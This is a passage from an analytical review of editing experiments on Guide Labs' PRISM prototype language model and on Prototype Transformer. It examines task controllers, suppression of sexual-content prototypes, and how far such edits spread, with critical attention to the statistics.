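In the first editing experiment, the developers used labelled questions, rather than a person's judgement, to determine which prototypes to turn up or down. They froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and trained a "controller" for each multiple-choice task. A controller is a linear correction that raises or lowers an answer's score depending on which prototypes are active. They trained each controller on the task's training questions and tested it on separate ones.

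For comparison, they trained the same kind of controller on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained after the language model to rewrite that model's hidden states as sums of a few features. The autoencoder had as many features as PRISM had prototypes, with the same number active at a time.

| Task | PRISM alone (%) | With prototype controller (%) | Change (points) | Change with autoencoder controller (points) |
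|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | +1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | +6.39 | +1.70 |
| Mean | 40.58 | 43.30 | +2.72 | +0.32 |

ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, accounts for well over half of the total gain. Without it, the mean gain would be 1.50 points. The gain on OpenBookQA is ten questions out of 500. Neither controller gave consistent gains on tasks with only two possible answers, and the developers left those tasks out of the mean. They suspect that such tasks depend more on calibration and on how likely each answer is to begin with.

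The autoencoder is a useful control because its controller learned from the same labelled questions, so access to the answers can't explain the difference. But it was a rather weak baseline, because it trained on 10 million tokens, while the prototypes trained along with the model on 10 billion. A correction fitted directly to the hidden state would have been a harder test, since the hidden state contains all the information that the prototypes do.

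The controller's changes are at least readable. For example, one question was what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb that gives similar light. Without the controller, the model chose "white light". The controller turned down a prototype for colours and brightness and turned up two for electricity and heat, and the answer changed to "heat". The training texts behind those two prototypes include a passage on how a filament converts electricity into heat. Adjusting prototypes this way is close to refitting the class weights of a text classifier, but the correction applies only when the model is answering that task, so it cannot change what the model writes elsewhere.

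### Suppressing sexual content

The second experiment changed the text the model generates. The developers compared each prototype's favoured tokens with a list of sexual keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes (0.52%). They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts of up to 128 tokens, using the same prompt and random seed for both texts in a pair but suppressing the flagged prototypes at α = −5 in only one.

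A language model, Mistral-Small-24B, scored each text from 0 to 2 for both sexual content and writing quality. The mean sexual-content score fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while quality barely changed, with means of 1.010 and 1.003. When the developers tried other strengths, the sexual-content score kept falling as suppression increased. Quality held steady up to α = −5 but dropped sharply at α = −20.

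The published counts show how individual pairs changed:

| Score without suppression | Pairs | Score of 0 with suppression | Score of 1 or 2 with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 | 2,060 |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 | 5,521 |
| 2 | 555 | 475 | 80 |

The share of texts with any sexual content fell from about 66% to 15%, which is a large effect for so few prototypes and no retraining. But in 2,060 pairs, only the suppressed text had sexual content. The mean score of 0.154 implies that between 14 and 64 suppressed texts got the top score of 2, none of them from the 555 pairs whose unsuppressed text had scored 2.

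Chance probably accounts for many of these reversals. Once one token differs, the two texts in a pair diverge, and a second unsuppressed text from the same prompt would often get a different score too. Chance also affects the developers' result for the 555 worst cases, where the mean fell from 2.0 to 0.144. They picked those cases because the first text had scored 2, so a second text would probably have scored lower even without suppression. A third text per prompt, generated without suppression and with a new seed, would have provided a control. The overall fall from 0.668 to 0.154 doesn't depend on selecting cases by their first score.

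### How far the suppression reached

The suppression mostly removed text that was not explicit. A score of 1 covers restrained writing about sexuality, including clinical, survey and policy discussion, and texts with that score made up 97% of the original total. Only 1.1% of the unsuppressed texts scored 2. A hospital or school that wanted to block explicit text might want to keep the rest.

The keyword filter also caught prototypes that are only loosely related to sex. Of the two flagged prototypes that the developers print, one makes "woman", "girl", "transgender" and "lesbian" more likely as well as "sexual", and the other concerns sexual health and relationships. The developers acknowledge that some flagged prototypes cover general language about gender and demographics, and leave stricter filtering to future work. Subtracting such a prototype makes words like "woman" less likely wherever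 the context resembles it, which could include an article about women's football.

Two details of the method widen the reach further. First, when suppressing, the program uses the similarity to every selected prototype, even those outside the top 32, so it can change a token's score even when no selected prototype appears in the explanation. Second, setting α = −5 has a much stronger effect than deletion. For the "Cancer" prototype at an activation of 0.3, deletion would divide the odds of the word "cancer" by about 4, while α = −5 would divide them by about 770.

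Prototypes that are active in many contexts are another risk. In the small model trained on children's stories, 73% of random pairs of tokens shared at least one active prototype. The figure would be only about 22% if each token activated 16 of the 1,024 prototypes at random, with all equally likely. Some prototypes are evidently active across much unrelated text, and suppressing one would affect all of that text.

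An edit's effects also compound during generation, because each changed token becomes part of the context for later tokens. If an edit changed the chosen token 1% of the time, about 72% of 128-token texts would contain at least one change, and everything after the first change could differ.

The experiment did not measure locality. Its prompts were designed to draw out sexual content, so the scores are little evidence of how the suppression affects recipes or medical advice. The quality score doesn't measure locality either, since it rates fluency and coherence, not whether the text still answers the prompt. In one published pair, the suppressed text drifts into camera settings and the remark "Mankind may never know our past", yet its quality score is 1, the same as the unsuppressed text's. A better test would run ordinary text through the model with and without the suppression and compare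 the probabilities at each position. Because the text is fixed, both runs would predict each word from the same preceding text.

The experiment used a keyword list to choose which prototypes to suppress and a language model to judge the results, with no users involved in either step. It shows that suppression can work, but not that a person reading the prototypes would pick the right ones.

Editing without refitting avoids two failures seen in text classifiers, where class weights can rise to replace the lost evidence and the encoder can relearn what the user removed. The user can also switch the edit off immediately. But the transformer beneath the prototype layer still retains whatever it learned. The developers describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of some of the training data, which goes beyond what they tested. They acknowledge that the prototypes expose only the model's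 last step, and that retraining could change the hidden states that determine which prototypes become active. They call for studies of retraining and for prototypes in earlier layers.

### Who has tested it

PRISM comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models. Dan Ley, then a research intern there, and Julius Adebayo, its co-founder and chief executive, announced the model in December 2025. The company therefore has a stake in the results, and no one appears to have tested the edits independently. As of 29 October 2026, the company's blog listed no further posts on PRISM.

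Guide Labs has used a similar approach in a different model, Steerling-8B, whose units are labelled concepts instead of prototypes. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them while the model runs. A sceptical forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is less of a worry for PRISM's arithmetic, because subtracting a contribution always changes the token scores by a known amount, but the labels could still mislead, since a prototype called "Cancer" may also support tokens that its label doesn't suggest.

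### Edits inside Prototype Transformer

Prototype Transformer uses prototypes in every layer instead of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Each layer has 32 prototypes, each with its own channel. Earlier tokens write to the channels whose prototypes they resemble, and the current token reads from the channels in a similar way. A channel holds a weighted average of what the earlier tokens wrote, with older tokens usually counting for less.

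Yordanov and colleagues looked at the sentences that activated each prototype most, chose prototypes that seemed to stand for a concept, and disabled them. They did this by replacing the prototype with random numbers, by blocking writing to its channel or by blocking reading from it. Then they measured the probability of a related word in a handful of test sentences. Blocking writing had these effects, all as relative changes:

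| Target word or concept | Mean change in probability (%) | Largest fall (%) | Mean change in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | −3.13 | −16.60 | −0.08 |
| "girls" | −2.36 | −10.67 | −0.18 |
| COVID | −4.52 | −21.97 | +0.76 |
| New Zealand | −9.96 | −21.54 | +1.62 |
| "mental" | −0.73 | −2.20 | −1.20 |

Yordanov and colleagues call these edits "highly surgical". The New Zealand result is the best support for that description, because the probability fell in all four test sentences. The other results are weaker than they look from the averages.

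The probability of "women" fell most, from 3.2% to 2.7%, in the sentence that the researchers had found by searching for the strongest activation of the prototype. In the other four sentences, which were about the same subject, it changed by an average of +0.2%, so the effect didn't carry over. Blocking reading from the same channel raised the probability by 7.6% in the first sentence, which a user who took the prototype to mean "female" could not have predicted.

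The researchers trained the model from three random starts and found a COVID prototype each time, which is good evidence that such prototypes form reliably. But the mean change of −4.52% uses whichever of the three models showed the most negative change for each sentence. The individual models' means were +0.2%, −0.6% and −0.1%. In the third model, the same edit raised the probability of "COVID" by 27% in a sentence about hospitals and lowered it by 22% in one about rehabilitation.

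The perplexity figures come from the same test sentences, so they don't show what the edits did to unrelated text. There is reason to expect some effect, because a language model that reviewed the ten sequences that most activated each prototype found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype. Yordanov and colleagues themselves warn against trusting the labels too much. An edit to one of these prototypes also passes through every later layer before reaching the output, so its effect can't be read from a fixed list of token scores, as it can in PRISM.
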